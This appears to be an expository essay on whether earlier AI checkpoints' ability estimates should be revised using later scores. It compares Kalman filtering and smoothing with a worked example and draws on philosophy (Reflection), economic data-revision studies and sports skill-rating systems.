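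Individual revisions will still differ from zero, and the law of total variance gives their typical size. The present uncertainty about $x_k$ has two parts, the uncertainty that later scores will remove and the uncertainty that will remain. In a linear-Gaussian model, the remaining variance does not depend on what the scores turn out to be, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(m_{k|T} - m_{k|k} \mid y_{1:k}) = P_{k|k} - P_{k|T}.$$

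For the first checkpoint, the revision has an expected variance of $8 - 5.5 = 2.5$, or a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Weighting the innovations by 1/4 and 1/8 gives the same variance, $32/16 + 32/64 = 2.5$. The actual revision of 1 point was therefore unremarkable. The second checkpoint's estimate rose by 3 points, although the expected standard deviation of its revision was only about 1.4, because the surprising third score affected it more strongly.

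Smoothing makes estimates change more gradually within one training run, but it makes the estimates for a given checkpoint vary more across runs. If the evaluator repeated the example with many new training runs, the filtered estimates for the first checkpoint would have a variance of 8 around the prior mean of 60, and the smoothed estimates would have a variance of 10.5. The smoothed estimates vary more because they use more evidence, which moves them further from the prior mean and closer to the true abilities, whose variance is 16.

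### Reflection

Philosophers know the idea behind the zero expected revision as the Reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it as

$$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A) = r) = r,$$

where $Cr_0$ and $Cr_1$ are a person's degrees of belief now and later. The formula asks people to treat their future selves as experts. If the evaluator somehow learned after the first test that their final estimate would be 63, they should adopt 63 immediately, without waiting to see the scores that would justify it. And if they do not know what the final estimate will be, the present one should be the average of the possibilities. Spohn (2023) states the principle in terms of a person's whole later probability distribution, not just their later probability for one claim. The difference does not matter in the example, because the final variance is known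 in advance and the final mean determines everything else.

Another argument for Reflection is based on accuracy. According to *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013), a present credence is irrational if some other credence is closer to every credence the person might hold later. The resulting norm applies to a belief and an updating rule together. An evaluator can therefore check it before any later scores arrive, by asking whether today's estimate equals the average of the estimates the planned smoother might produce.

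Goldstein reached similar conclusions within statistics. *Prior inferences for posterior judgements* (Goldstein, 1997) looks for the minimal consistency over time that lets people say something meaningful now about their later judgements. Under one proposal, temporal sure preference, someone who is certain to prefer one option later should not strictly prefer the alternative now. This principle does not require the later judgement to come from Bayes' rule, so it suits an evaluator who plans to revise old estimates partly by discussion. Goldstein also gives the results a geometric interpretation. In the example, the revision and the remaining error are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the present variance ($2.5 + 5.5 = 8$), just as the squares of a right triangle's two shorter sides add up to the square of the longest.

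#### When a future self is not an expert

Briggs collects six kinds of counterexample to Reflection. In David Christensen's example, a person knows that they will soon take a drug that makes people almost certain they can fly by flapping their arms. This should not raise their present confidence that they can fly. In William Talbott's, someone eating spaghetti knows that they will later forget the meal and, based on how often they eat spaghetti, give only a 10 percent probability to having eaten it. This gives them no reason to doubt now that they are eating spaghetti. In Patrick Maher's, a magician is so eloquent that he will convince the listener he knows how a coin landed, whether or not he does.

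The magician example is the closest parallel to AI evaluation. Suppose an evaluator expects the developer to train later checkpoints on the test questions. The later scores will rise, and a smoother that does not account for this training will raise the estimate for the first checkpoint. The evaluator can predict this revision, but should change the observation model rather than raise the estimate now. Once inflated scores no longer count as evidence of ability, the expected revision is zero again. Talbott's spaghetti example corresponds to a laboratory that plans to delete its early results and re-estimate everything from what is left.

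Christensen argues that beliefs held at different times need not be consistent, any more than the beliefs of two different people, so bets made at different times prove nothing. Briggs objects that inference and planning depend on some consistency between a person's earlier and later beliefs. In defence of Reflection, Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock suggest that it describes a mildly idealised reasoner, who makes errors but does not expect them to lean in one direction. In a later article, van Fraassen (1995) defended and generalised the principle without relying on Dutch books. He also responded to cases like that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would impair his judgement.

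Briggs proposes Qualified Reflection, which applies only to people who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence. Someone who is nearly certain of this should come close to satisfying the original Reflection principle. On this view, the Dutch book against breaking conditionalization shows incoherence, while the one against breaking Reflection may show only self-doubt, which can be justified. This reading seems right for evaluation records. A predictable revision is a sign that the evaluator does not fully trust the procedure that will produce it, and the remedy is to repair the procedure if they can.

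### Testing a record of revisions

An outsider can test for predictable revisions without knowing how the evaluator made the estimates. The simplest test is a regression over many checkpoints:

$$m_{k|T} - m_{k|k} = \alpha + \beta\,m_{k|k} + \gamma z_k + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $z_k$ is any other information available at checkpoint $k$, such as the amount of training compute. If the estimates used the available information well, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ should all be zero.

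The regression separates two kinds of early estimate that *News or Noise* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) distinguishes in economic data. The first kind is the true value plus a measurement error. Revisions remove this noise, so they are correlated with the early estimate. The second kind is an efficient forecast that already allows for its own errors. Revisions then reflect news, meaning new information that the early estimate does not help to predict.

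Raw benchmark scores belong to the first kind. If the evaluator in the example published 64 as the estimate for the first checkpoint, the expected revision would be −2 points, because under the prior, half of any departure from 60 is expected to be test error. Across many runs, the regression would give a $\beta$ of −1/2 for raw scores and zero for filtered estimates. The regression must use the early estimate as the predictor, because revisions are correlated with the revised estimate even when the early estimates are properly filtered.

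#### Results from economic statistics

Mankiw and Shapiro studied successive official estimates of US economic growth for the 28 quarters from 1976 to 1982. The first estimate came out 15 days before the quarter ended, and the final one dated from February 1985. The revisions were large. The change in estimated inflation-adjusted growth between 15 days after the quarter and the final estimate had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. *The Nature of GNP Revisions*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, puts the average size of this revision at 1.6 points over 1974 to 1984, when growth averaged 2.9 percent.

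Even so, Mankiw and Shapiro found that the revisions were mostly unpredictable. None had a statistically significant correlation with earlier estimates, and neither interest rates nor stock returns helped to predict them. The standard deviation of growth across quarters also rose from 3.8 points in the first estimates to 4.6 in the final ones, as expected if the early estimates are cautious forecasts. The clearest exception was the small revision between 45 and 75 days after the quarter, which was upwards on average. They contrast these results with early figures for the US money supply, which behaved like noisy measurements, and suggest that judgement may explain the difference, since the officials estimating growth met to review and adjust the figures before release.

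Results for other countries' growth figures are mixed. *Real-time Data for Norway* (Bernhardsen, Eitrheim and colleagues, 2004) ran the same kind of regression on Norwegian data and found that none of about two dozen economic indicators predicted the revisions. Because there were so few observations, the paper added the indicators one at a time and could have missed a combination that predicted the revisions. It also reports an earlier study of the G7 countries by Faust and colleagues, which found that revisions were highly predictable for Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. For Canada, France and the United States, the early growth figure alone did not predict the revisions.

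#### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, test the size of revisions instead of their direction. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in an estimate, and prove that under rational updating its expected value equals the expected fall in variance. A person who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is probably overreacting, while one who becomes very certain with hardly any movement is probably underreacting.

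For the first checkpoint in the example, the estimate went from 62 to 61.5 to 63, so the movement was $0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5$. The variance also fell by 2.5, but the exact match is a coincidence, since the two need only be equal on average. For the second checkpoint, the movement was 9 and the variance fell by 2.

The test requires the variances as well as the estimates. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, can be very likely under some process, because an unlikely but enormous outcome can balance the swings. So if a developer publishes revised ability estimates without error bars, readers can't run this test. Probabilities of yes-or-no events don't have this problem, because a probability $p$ implies a variance of $p(1-p)$.

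Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three large sets of such probabilities:

| Source of the probabilities | Size | Movement divided by uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events | 3,408 people, 291 events | 1.20 |
| An algorithm giving teams' chances during baseball games | 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Betting prices during sports matches | 286,257 events | 1.05 |

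The forecasters moved 20 percent too much, and those who did so in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half. The baseball result shows that an automatic method need not be coherent. The algorithm used the results of similar past games, and Augenblick and Rabin suggest several ways this could go wrong, such as changes in the game since then or definitions of "similar" that leave out part of the score history. Excluding very small trades brought the ratio for the betting prices closer to the ideal, to 1.01.

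*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in experiments and in betting and financial market data, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A later checkpoint's score is usually weak evidence about an earlier checkpoint, and a direct retest is strong evidence. If evaluators who update by judgement share this tendency, they will revise old estimates too much after a new release and too little after a retest.

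#### Too few revisions

An AI developer's record is much shorter than any of these datasets. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, people overweighted each piece of evidence by a factor of 1.2. The movement test detected this 10 percent of the time with 10 belief histories, 23 percent with 30 and 62 percent with 100. A perfect Bayesian would fail the test about 5 percent of the time, so 10 histories give almost no information about an error of this size.

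Larger errors are easier to find. Suppose ability rises by an average of 4 points per checkpoint, but the evaluator in the example still assumes a random walk with no upward trend. Later scores will then tend to be higher than predicted, which will raise the first checkpoint's estimate by an average of 1.75 points. With ten separate training runs, the standard error of the average revision would be about 0.5 points, so the evaluator would probably notice.

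Ten consecutive checkpoints from one run are less informative than ten runs, because the same later score can revise the estimates for several checkpoints, as the surprising third score did for both earlier ones. In a long run with the example's variances, the revisions of neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5, and the average of 30 revisions is only about as precise as the average of 10 independent ones. Mankiw and Shapiro similarly note that revisions to growth figures for different quarters can be correlated without being predictable, since the final values arrive long after the next quarter's first estimate. A regression that treats such revisions as independent will overstate its precision. The evaluator can avoid this problem by testing the innovations, which should be uncorrelated from one checkpoint to the next if the model is right.

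### Disagreements between the two calculations

In practice, the filtered and smoothed calculations often use different inputs, commonly because the evaluator re-estimates the parameters. Suppose the evaluator raises $Q$ from 8 to 40 after seeing the large third innovation. If they rerun everything with the new value, both methods give 62.1 for the first checkpoint. If they use the new value only in the backward pass and keep the old filter output, they get 62.0, which is not correct for either value of $Q$. Even a full rerun can produce predictable revisions, because the original estimate treated an unknown $Q$ as known. A coherent method would treat $Q$ as unknown from the start and average over its possible values.

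Changes in the data have a similar effect. If someone corrects a score or changes the grading rules between the two calculations, the revision combines the effect of that change with the effect of the later checkpoints. Mankiw and Shapiro dealt with this by using growth figures with consistent definitions, and Bernhardsen and colleagues excluded major overhauls of the national accounts from their tests. An evaluator could store the original scores and grading rules and report the effect of each change separately.

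Approximations can also break the equality. When the relation between ability and score is curved, the exact beliefs are no longer Gaussian, and most software replaces them with Gaussian ones at each step. A filter that keeps $x_1$ in its state and a smoother that works backwards may make these replacements at different points and reach different answers. The gap between the answers roughly indicates how much the approximation matters, but a small gap is only weak reassurance because both methods may share the same error.

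### Coherent estimates can be wrong

The two calculations can agree exactly even if the statistical model is bad. Suppose the test questions inflate this AI model family's scores by 5 points, and the evaluator based the prior mean of 60 on earlier models' scores on the same questions. Every estimate is then 5 points too high. But the innovations are the same as they would be with a fair test, so the revisions still average zero and have the expected variance, and no analysis of them can detect the error.

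Coherence also doesn't determine how much to revise. An evaluator who puts no limit on $Q$ never revises anything, as their model implies, and passes every test in this section. Augenblick and Rabin note that someone can likewise pass their test while ignoring a piece of evidence entirely. The evaluator with a $Q$ of 8, who raises the first checkpoint's estimate to 63, is equally coherent. The two evaluators disagree about how much models change between checkpoints, and only evidence about the models can resolve that.

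## The case for keeping the estimate made at the time

Someone who wants old estimates to stand would leave the first checkpoint's published figure at 62, even though later scores have raised the estimate to 63. They can accept that 63 is probably closer to the truth. They argue that later readers need the 62 to judge the decision somebody made using it, and to find out how accurate the evaluator's estimates usually are.

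### Judging a decision by what was known

Suppose the test measures a dangerous ability, and the developer's policy allows it to release a checkpoint if the probability that the checkpoint's true ability exceeds 65 is below 15 percent. After the first score, the estimate is 62 with a variance of 8, which puts that probability at 14.4 percent. The developer releases the checkpoint and continues training. After the third score, the estimate for the released checkpoint is 63 with a variance of 5.5, and the probability is 19.7 percent. The release followed the policy, because two of the three scores behind the revised figure did not exist yet, but a critic who saw only that figure would conclude that the developer had broken it.

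The revised figure also depends on modelling choices the evaluator makes after seeing the later scores. If the evaluator responds to the surprising third score by raising the transition variance $Q$ from 8 to 40, the smoothed estimate becomes 62.1 with a variance of 6.9. The probability falls to 13.7 percent, and the release appears to comply with the policy after all. A developer with some freedom over $Q$ could pick the value that made its past release look better. Nobody could have adjusted the original 14.4 percent in this way, because the later scores had not arrived.

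Central banks' decisions have long been judged in hindsight in this way, because banks set interest rates using economic figures that statisticians later revise. In *How Do Data Revisions Affect the Evaluation and Conduct of Monetary Policy?*, Kozicki (2004) uses the term "policy regret" for cases where, judging by the revised data, a different action would have been better. Kozicki applied the Taylor rule, a formula that recommends an interest rate based on inflation, economic activity and an estimate of the equilibrium real interest rate, to up to 13 successive versions of the same US data. Between late 1987 and 2001, the highest and lowest recommendations for each quarter differed by almost 1.9 percentage points on average. The Federal Reserve typically moves its rate by 0.25 to 0.5 points at a meeting, so the choice of data version could easily make a sensible decision look like a serious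 mistake.

Revised data can also give a false picture of how decision-makers behave. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, found that researchers who infer the Federal Reserve's policy from revised figures describe it misleadingly, because officials were responding to the figures they had at the time. Similarly, if a researcher studying how cautious AI developers are compared their releases with smoothed estimates, a developer that applied its 15 percent limit strictly would seem to apply it erratically.

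### Real-time and retrospective estimates

Economists explicitly separate the two kinds of estimate for the natural rate of interest, or r-star, which is the inflation-adjusted interest rate they would expect when supply and demand are in balance and inflation is stable. They can't observe r-star, so they infer it from other data. In *Comparing Apples to Apples* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, Sophia Cho and the bank's president, John Williams, distinguish two questions. The real-time question is what r-star is, given the information available at the time, which corresponds to $m_{k|k}$. The retrospective question is what r-star was at some point in the past, given the information available today, which corresponds to $m_{k|T}$. Cho and Williams call the real-time question "typically more relevant in practice" for both financial markets and central banks.

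The New York Fed had published real-time estimates from its two models only since 2005 for one and 2015 for the other, with a gap during the COVID-19 pandemic. To extend the record, Cho and Williams constructed what they call "synthetic real-time" estimates. For each quarter back to the mid-1990s, they ran the models on the output and inflation figures as they stood then. Where no version of a series survived from the time, as with some import prices, they used the closest one available. This gave them a comparable series covering about 25 years, in which every estimate uses approximately the data an economist could have had at the time.

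A synthetic estimate is not a record of what anyone believed. One of the models dates from 2017, so its designers knew how the economy had developed since the 1990s, and some of that hindsight may have influenced its structure. But synthetic estimates can help to judge past work fairly. Suppose an evaluator had published the first checkpoint's raw score of 64 instead of the filtered estimate of 62. The 2-point difference comes from the method, so it is fair to criticise the evaluator for it if better methods were available. The smoother adds a further 1-point difference, which comes from scores that nobody had at the time.

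Real-time estimates are also the only fair basis for testing predictions. In Liberty Street Economics' *Are Financial Markets Good Predictors of R‑Star?* (2025), Cho and Williams used their new series to test whether estimates of r-star predicted real interest rates three years later. The model's real-time estimates had some predictive power, while yields on inflation-protected government bonds had essentially none. They had only revised estimates for one competing measure, and they warn that these are not directly comparable with the real-time ones.

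In the checkpoint example, suppose an evaluator wants to know how well the second checkpoint's estimate predicts the third checkpoint's score. The filtered estimate of 61 missed the score of 73 by 12 points. The smoothed estimate of 64 missed it by only 9, but the smoother had used the 73 to produce the 64. Over many training runs, the errors would have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points for the filtered estimates and 4.2 for the smoothed ones. An evaluator who had kept only the smoothed estimates would therefore understate the typical prediction error by about a quarter.

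### Separating the sources of a revision

Orphanides and van Norden (1999), in *The Reliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, used old versions of US data to test how reliable real-time estimates of the output gap were. The output gap is the percentage difference between what an economy produces and its trend or potential level, and like an AI model's ability, it has to be estimated. *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2001, journal version 2002) extended the analysis to output gap models that also use inflation.

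For each quarter from 1966 to 1997, they calculated up to four estimates with the same method:

- The Real-Time estimate uses the data exactly as published at the time.
- The Quasi-Real estimate covers the same period but uses the corrected data, as they stood in early 2000. The method's parameters still come only from data up to the quarter in question.
- The Quasi-Final estimate is a filtered estimate from the corrected data, with parameters that come from the whole record. Only state-space models have this version, because they estimate parameters and unobserved quantities in separate steps.
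- The Final estimate uses the corrected data, the whole-record parameters and, for state-space models, a smoother.

Each estimate differs from the one before it in a single respect, so the total revision splits into three parts:

$$\text{Final} - \text{Real-Time} = \underbrace{(\text{Final} - \text{Quasi-Final})}_{\text{smoothing}} + \underbrace{(\text{Quasi-Final} - \text{Quasi-Real})}_{\text{parameters}} + \underbrace{(\text{Quasi-Real} - \text{Real-Time})}_{\text{data corrections}}$$

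The table gives the typical size (root mean square) of each part for the four state-space models, in percentage points. The parts can offset each other, so their typical sizes do not add up to the total.

| Model | Total revision | Smoothing | Parameters | Data corrections | Standard deviation of the final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | 2.78 | 1.03 | 1.68 | 1.19 | 2.37 |
| Kuttner | 3.97 | 0.60 | 2.82 | 1.14 | 3.63 |
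| Harvey-Clark | 1.82 | 1.44 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 2.17 |
| Gerlach-Smets | 2.17 | 1.02 | 2.09 | 2.05 | 1.95 |

The revisions were about as large as the output gap itself. For five of the eight methods in the full study, the real-time and final estimates put the economy on opposite sides of its trend more than 40 percent of the time. The revisions were also persistent, with a correlation of at least 0.8 between one quarter's revision and the next for every method.

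The reasons for the revisions varied between models. The Watson and Kuttner models assume that the economy's trend growth rate is constant, but growth slowed during the period. As new data arrived, their estimates of that rate kept falling, which also changed their estimates of past gaps. The Harvey-Clark model lets trend growth vary, and most of its revisions came from smoothing. The Gerlach-Smets model's Quasi-Real estimates were unstable. They enter the parameter and data parts of the revisions with opposite signs, so both parts look large although they partly cancel.

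If these revisions are improvements, the typical error in the real-time estimates is at least as large as the typical revision, because the final estimates contain errors too. In the checkpoint example, the first checkpoint's filtered estimate has a typical error of 2.8 points, while its revision has a standard deviation of 1.6.

#### Checking the stated uncertainty

Orphanides and van Norden also tested whether the models' estimates of their own accuracy were realistic. They calculated the expected size of the revisions from the filtered and smoothed variances, as in the checkpoint example, and allowed for uncertain parameters. For the Watson model, the total revisions had a typical size of 2.79 points, but the expected standard error averaged 1.88. For the Kuttner model, the figures were 3.98 and 1.32. Chance is very unlikely to explain either difference. The Harvey-Clark model passed the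 test, with figures of 1.82 and 1.75.

When they tested only the revisions due to smoothing, the Watson and Kuttner models no longer showed this strong evidence of overconfidence. Their excess error came from parameters and data. This result is probably the best argument against overwriting a record. A researcher with only today's data and parameters could run the filter and the smoother over the whole history and find that the revisions were about as large as the model predicts. The researcher would conclude that the model's error bars were reliable, when in practice its users had faced much larger errors. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* similarly reports that both the estimates and the measures of their uncertainty can be unreliable, based on simulated real-time experiments for the eurozone.

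AI evaluators will probably face the same problem. A developer that smooths its complete release history with one set of parameters can report how much the later scores changed the earlier estimates. That comparison doesn't include the effects of grading bugs the developer has since fixed or any poor guesses it once made about $Q$.

### Choosing the version to compare with

Measuring the reliability of an old estimate requires a later one to compare it with, and the later one may change again. Edge and Rudd (2016), in *Real-time properties of the Federal Reserve's output gap*, found that the Federal Reserve staff's own real-time estimates had become more reliable since the mid-1990s. Quast and Wolters (2023), in *The Federal Reserve's Output Gap*, repeated the comparison using a later set of final estimates. They divided the standard deviation of the revisions by that of the final gap, so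 a lower ratio means more reliable real-time estimates:

| Quarters estimated | Ratio with final estimates from about two years later | Ratio with final estimates from December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1992 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1994–2006 | 0.49 | 0.93 |

On this measure, reliability improved between the two periods with the earlier final estimates, but not with the 2016 estimates. Most of the difference comes from one revision in March 2012, when the staff reconsidered the economy's potential after the financial crisis and changed their estimates for years as far back as the 1990s. With either version, the real-time estimates for 1980–1992 were more than 2 points too low on average, and this bias was gone by the second period.

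Quast and Wolters point out that some revisions to the distant past may only keep a series consistent, without improving anyone's understanding of that period. The newest version is therefore not automatically the best one to use. They suggest comparing each real-time estimate with the first substantially revised version after the next recession. An AI evaluator could likewise decide in advance when to make the comparison, such as after the next major correction to the test. Otherwise, they could choose the date that makes their old estimates look most accurate.

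These findings count against keeping only the original figures. An evaluator can also learn very little about the reliability of real-time estimates without something to compare them with. The evaluator needs every dated version, and outsiders need access to them. The Federal Reserve publishes its staff estimates after about five years, so outsiders could not have seen the effect of the March 2012 revision until 2017, a year after Edge and Rudd's article appeared.

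### An archive for model evaluations

For AI models, the equivalent archive would contain the original scores, the corrected scores, the parameters as estimated at each date and the estimates from the full record. Suppose that a grading bug originally gave the second checkpoint a score of 56 instead of 60, and that the evaluator later fixed the bug and raised $Q$ from 8 to 40. The archive would then allow these four estimates of the second checkpoint's ability:

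| Estimate | Scores used | $Q$ | Second checkpoint's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time | 64, 56 | 8 | 59 |
| Quasi-Real | 64, 60 | 8 | 61 |
| Quasi-Final | 64, 60 | 40 | 60.5 |
| Final | 64, 60, 73 | 40 | 62.7 |

The estimate rose by 3.7 points, from 59 to 62.7. Fixing the bug added 2 points, changing $Q$ subtracted 0.5, and smoothing added 2.2. A reader who saw only those two numbers might attribute the whole increase to the third checkpoint's success.

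The split depends on the order of the steps. If the evaluator changed $Q$ first, that change would lower the estimate by 1.5 points, and fixing the bug would then raise it by 3. Evaluators who want to compare revisions over time should therefore use the same order each time. They also need to decide how to classify the effect of data corrections on the parameters. Orphanides and van Norden re-estimate the parameters from the corrected data for their Quasi-Real series, so they count this effect as part of the data corrections. An evaluator who reuses the archived parameters would count it as a parameter change.

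Besides scores, the archive should include the model's answers, so that somebody can grade them again. It should also include the prompts, compute budget, grading rules and an identifier for the exact model file, so that somebody can reproduce the evaluation. The New York Fed's *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* page shows that an institution can routinely maintain much of such an archive. It publishes real-time estimates alongside current ones, as well as the current code and the code the bank used before the pandemic.

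Some published figures need to stay fixed because other people have built agreements on them. According to Kozicki, when the US Bureau of Labor Statistics improves its methods for the consumer price index, it generally applies them only to new figures, partly because revising old ones would cause trouble wherever wages depend on the index. If past inflation were revised down, for instance, it would be unclear whether employees should repay past raises. But this makes old and new figures hard to compare. With the methods of 1998, measured inflation would have been 0.45 percentage points lower on average between 1978 and 1998. The bureau therefore publishes a separate research series that applies current methods to the past. Evaluators could do the same for a benchmark score that a contract or safety policy refers to, keeping one figure fixed while they continue to improve another.

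### Keeping the record and changing the belief

Someone who favours revision can accept all of this, because an archive can record that the evaluator's estimate was 62 on the day of release without committing anyone to the claim that the checkpoint's ability is probably close to 62. Later scores can make that claim less plausible, but they don't change what the evaluator estimated at the time.

Under the coherence condition, an evaluator who still accepts the model and all three scores cannot keep 62 as their current estimate, because their own assumptions imply 63. The condition still allows a rule about records and responsibility, under which evaluators keep every estimate with its date, never replace one without saying so, and judge each decision by the estimate available at the time.

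Even this version of the argument does not justify using the old estimate for new decisions. Cho and Williams are right that real-time estimates usually matter more to a central bank, which sets today's interest rate and cannot change the rate for 1998. A developer, however, can still be running a model it released a year ago, and it has to keep deciding whether to continue. In the example, the developer followed its policy when it released the first checkpoint, because the probability of a dangerous level of ability was then 14.4 percent. If it still accepts the original statistical model after the third score, that probability is 19.7 percent, and the same policy would no longer allow the release.

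## The case for revising earlier estimates from later checkpoints

A developer that still runs the first checkpoint needs the best current estimate of what that checkpoint can do. The case for revision is that later scores improve this estimate, because checkpoints from one training run share most of their training. A checkpoint saved 90 percent of the way through, for example, lacks only the last tenth of the final model's training. A single test is also an imprecise measure of any checkpoint, since a 150-question test has a typical error of about 4 points.

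Later scores help show whether an odd result was a real change or bad luck. In the example, the first checkpoint scored 64 and the second scored 60. At that point the evaluator could not tell whether the model had got worse, and the filter's estimate for the second checkpoint was 61. If the third checkpoint had scored 55, the smoother would have lowered that estimate to 59.5, because two low scores in a row suggest a real decline. The third checkpoint scored 73, so the smoother raised the estimate to 64. This reasoning works best for lasting changes. If the model got worse for a short stretch of training and then recovered, its scores would look like those of a steady model with one unlucky test, and the smoother would wrongly remove part of the dip.

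In a long run with the example's variances, later scores reduce the variance of a checkpoint's estimate from 8 to 5.33, as much as retesting that checkpoint on another 150 new questions would. This improvement is usually free, because the evaluator has already paid to test the later checkpoints. It is most valuable when nobody can run the old model again, as with the April version of Zhang and Esposito's interviewing agent.

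The calculation assumes the evaluator has the right value of $Q$. Sports statisticians, who use the same methods on much longer records, have been able to check whether later results improve earlier estimates.

### Skill ratings in sport

Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023), in *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, treat the skill of each player or team as an unobserved state and match results as noisy measurements of it. In their basic model, skill follows a random walk whose variance grows with the time between matches:

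$$x_{t'} \mid x_t \sim N\big(x_t,\ \tau^2(t'-t)\big)$$

Here $\tau$ sets how fast skills change. The probability of a home win is an S-shaped function of $(x^h - x^a - \epsilon)/s$, where $x^h$ and $x^a$ are the home and away sides' skills, $\epsilon$ allows for draws and $s$ sets the scale. The model can handle irregular gaps between matches, so it would also suit AI releases, which rarely come at regular intervals.

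Duffield and colleagues use the English football club Tottenham from 2011 to 2023 as one example. The filtered rating reacts strongly to individual results, while the smoothed rating changes more gradually. Their graph marks each change of manager so that readers can compare the managers' records. The smoothed rating rises under Villas-Boas and in Pochettino's early years, then falls towards the end of Pochettino's time, though perhaps less sharply than the filtered rating does. A second version of the model uses the number of goals and gives each team separate ratings for attack and defence. In this version, the club's decline in 2022 is mainly in its defence rating.

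Duffield and colleagues recommend filtering for decisions about upcoming matches, such as seeding, scheduling and betting. They recommend smoothing for judging the past, because a filtered rating is never updated with later results. An AI developer asking which change to its training recipe helped is judging the past, much like a club reviewing its former managers. Smoothing can also help people who care only about current ratings, because they still need a value for $\tau$. A common way to estimate it alternates between smoothing the whole record and choosing the parameters that best fit the smoothed estimates.

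The evidence given for the smoothed Tottenham curve is that it looks more realistic. This is a weak test because the model assumes gradual change and so tends to produce gradual curves. The accuracy figures are for predictions of upcoming matches, which can't use later results, so they don't test the smoothing.

#### Measured gains over filters

TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft uses for online games, is a filter. *TrueSkill Through Time* (Dangauthier et al., 2008) turned it into a smoother and applied it to about 3.5 million chess games from 1850 to 2006. In the paper's example, player A beats player B, who later turns out to be very strong, having repeatedly beaten a very strong player C. A's win now looks more impressive, but the filter cannot go back and raise A's rating. The smoother raises its estimate of B's earlier skill and then, because A beat B, its estimate of A's. The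 second step resembles a joint refit of models and benchmarks, with A as a model and B as a benchmark that proved harder than expected.

Dangauthier and colleagues also estimated from the data how fast skill changes. Their model fitted best with a typical change of 60 points a year, on a scale where players' initial skills have a standard deviation of 400. It fitted less well if it held each player's skill constant or treated a player's skill in different years as unrelated. With enough checkpoints, an evaluator could choose $Q$ in the same way. But they compared the smoother only with a naive model that gives every game the same probabilities, so their results do not show how much the smoother improves on a filter.

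*TrueSkill Through Time* (Landfried and Mocskos, 2025) made that comparison in four sports. The table gives the geometric mean of the probabilities each method assigned to the actual results, so higher is better. The first two methods use only results from before the day of the match. The method in the last column uses the entire record, including later matches, except the match being predicted.

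| Sport | Matches tested | Filter, earlier results | Smoother, earlier results | Smoother, all other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 186,361 | 0.5722 | 0.5760 | 0.5908 |
| Basketball | 20,300 | 0.5316 | 0.5318 | 0.5382 |
| Chess | 92,004 | 0.3580 | 0.3584 | 0.3641 |
| Football | 5,759 | 0.3921 | 0.3963 | 0.3974 |

The second method forecasts the next match better than the first because TrueSkill's filter is approximate. It stores a separate mean and variance for each player and ignores the correlations between players. Under the coherence condition, an exact filter and an exact smoother would give the same estimate of the present, so going back over old matches would not improve the forecast. Landfried and Mocskos illustrate the problem with three players of constant skill, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each player has one win and one loss, so the ratings should be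 equal. The filter rates A at −2.7 and B at 0.1, while the smoother rates all three at zero.

The last column is more relevant to revising old estimates. In tennis, adding the rest of the record raised the average from 0.5760 to 0.5908, about four times the improvement from replacing the filter. Later results therefore contain information about how good players were at the time of earlier matches. The benefit was much smaller in football, where the average rose by only 0.0011. These figures also include the benefit of other matches on the same day and of better estimates of the opponents' skills, so they do not isolate the effect of a player's own later results.

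Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* jointly estimates every player's rating at every date, using games from an online server for the board game Go. On 2.3 million test games, this method picked the winner 55.79 percent of the time. The filters did slightly worse, with 55.54 percent for TrueSkill, 55.52 for Glicko and 55.12 for Elo, the traditional chess system. The games are hard to predict because the server pairs players of similar strength. With this many games, a difference of about 0.09 percentage points is statistically significant.

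Coulom also tested a method that uses all the games but assumes that skill never changes. It reached 55.67 percent, beating all three filters and achieving about half of the whole-history method's advantage over TrueSkill, even though many beginners on the server were improving quickly. Coulom blames the filters' inaccuracy on the correlations they ignore. An evaluator with a few dozen checkpoints can run an exact filter, so smoothing would not improve the estimate of the latest checkpoint in this way, but it might still improve estimates of the earlier ones.

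### How much scores vary between checkpoints

Smoothing helps more when individual scores are noisy. *Signal and Noise* reports that the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points within the last 30 checkpoints of training. If the scores were independent and normally distributed around a constant level, this range would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. A half-point difference between two of these checkpoints would then be weak evidence that one was better than the other.

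The paper measures noise by dividing the standard deviation of the last few scores in a run by their mean, which requires no extra training. To check this measure, the researchers trained ten models that differed only in their random starting weights and ten that differed only in the order of their training data. Across benchmarks, the measure accounted for 82 percent of the variance in the noise from starting weights and 86 percent of that from data order. The measure misses any error that all the checkpoints share because they answered the same questions.

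The researchers then tested whether averaging over checkpoints leads to better decisions. Developers often train small models on several datasets to choose one for a large model. Using 25 datasets, the researchers counted how often two small models ranked a pair of datasets in the same order as two large ones. Using only the final checkpoints, the rankings by average score on 30 benchmarks matched for 68.9 percent of pairs. Averaging the small models' scores over their last few checkpoints raised this to 70.7 percent, and doing the same for the large models raised it to 71.3 percent. Averaging also reduced the error in predicting a larger model's score from smaller ones on 20 of the 30 benchmarks.

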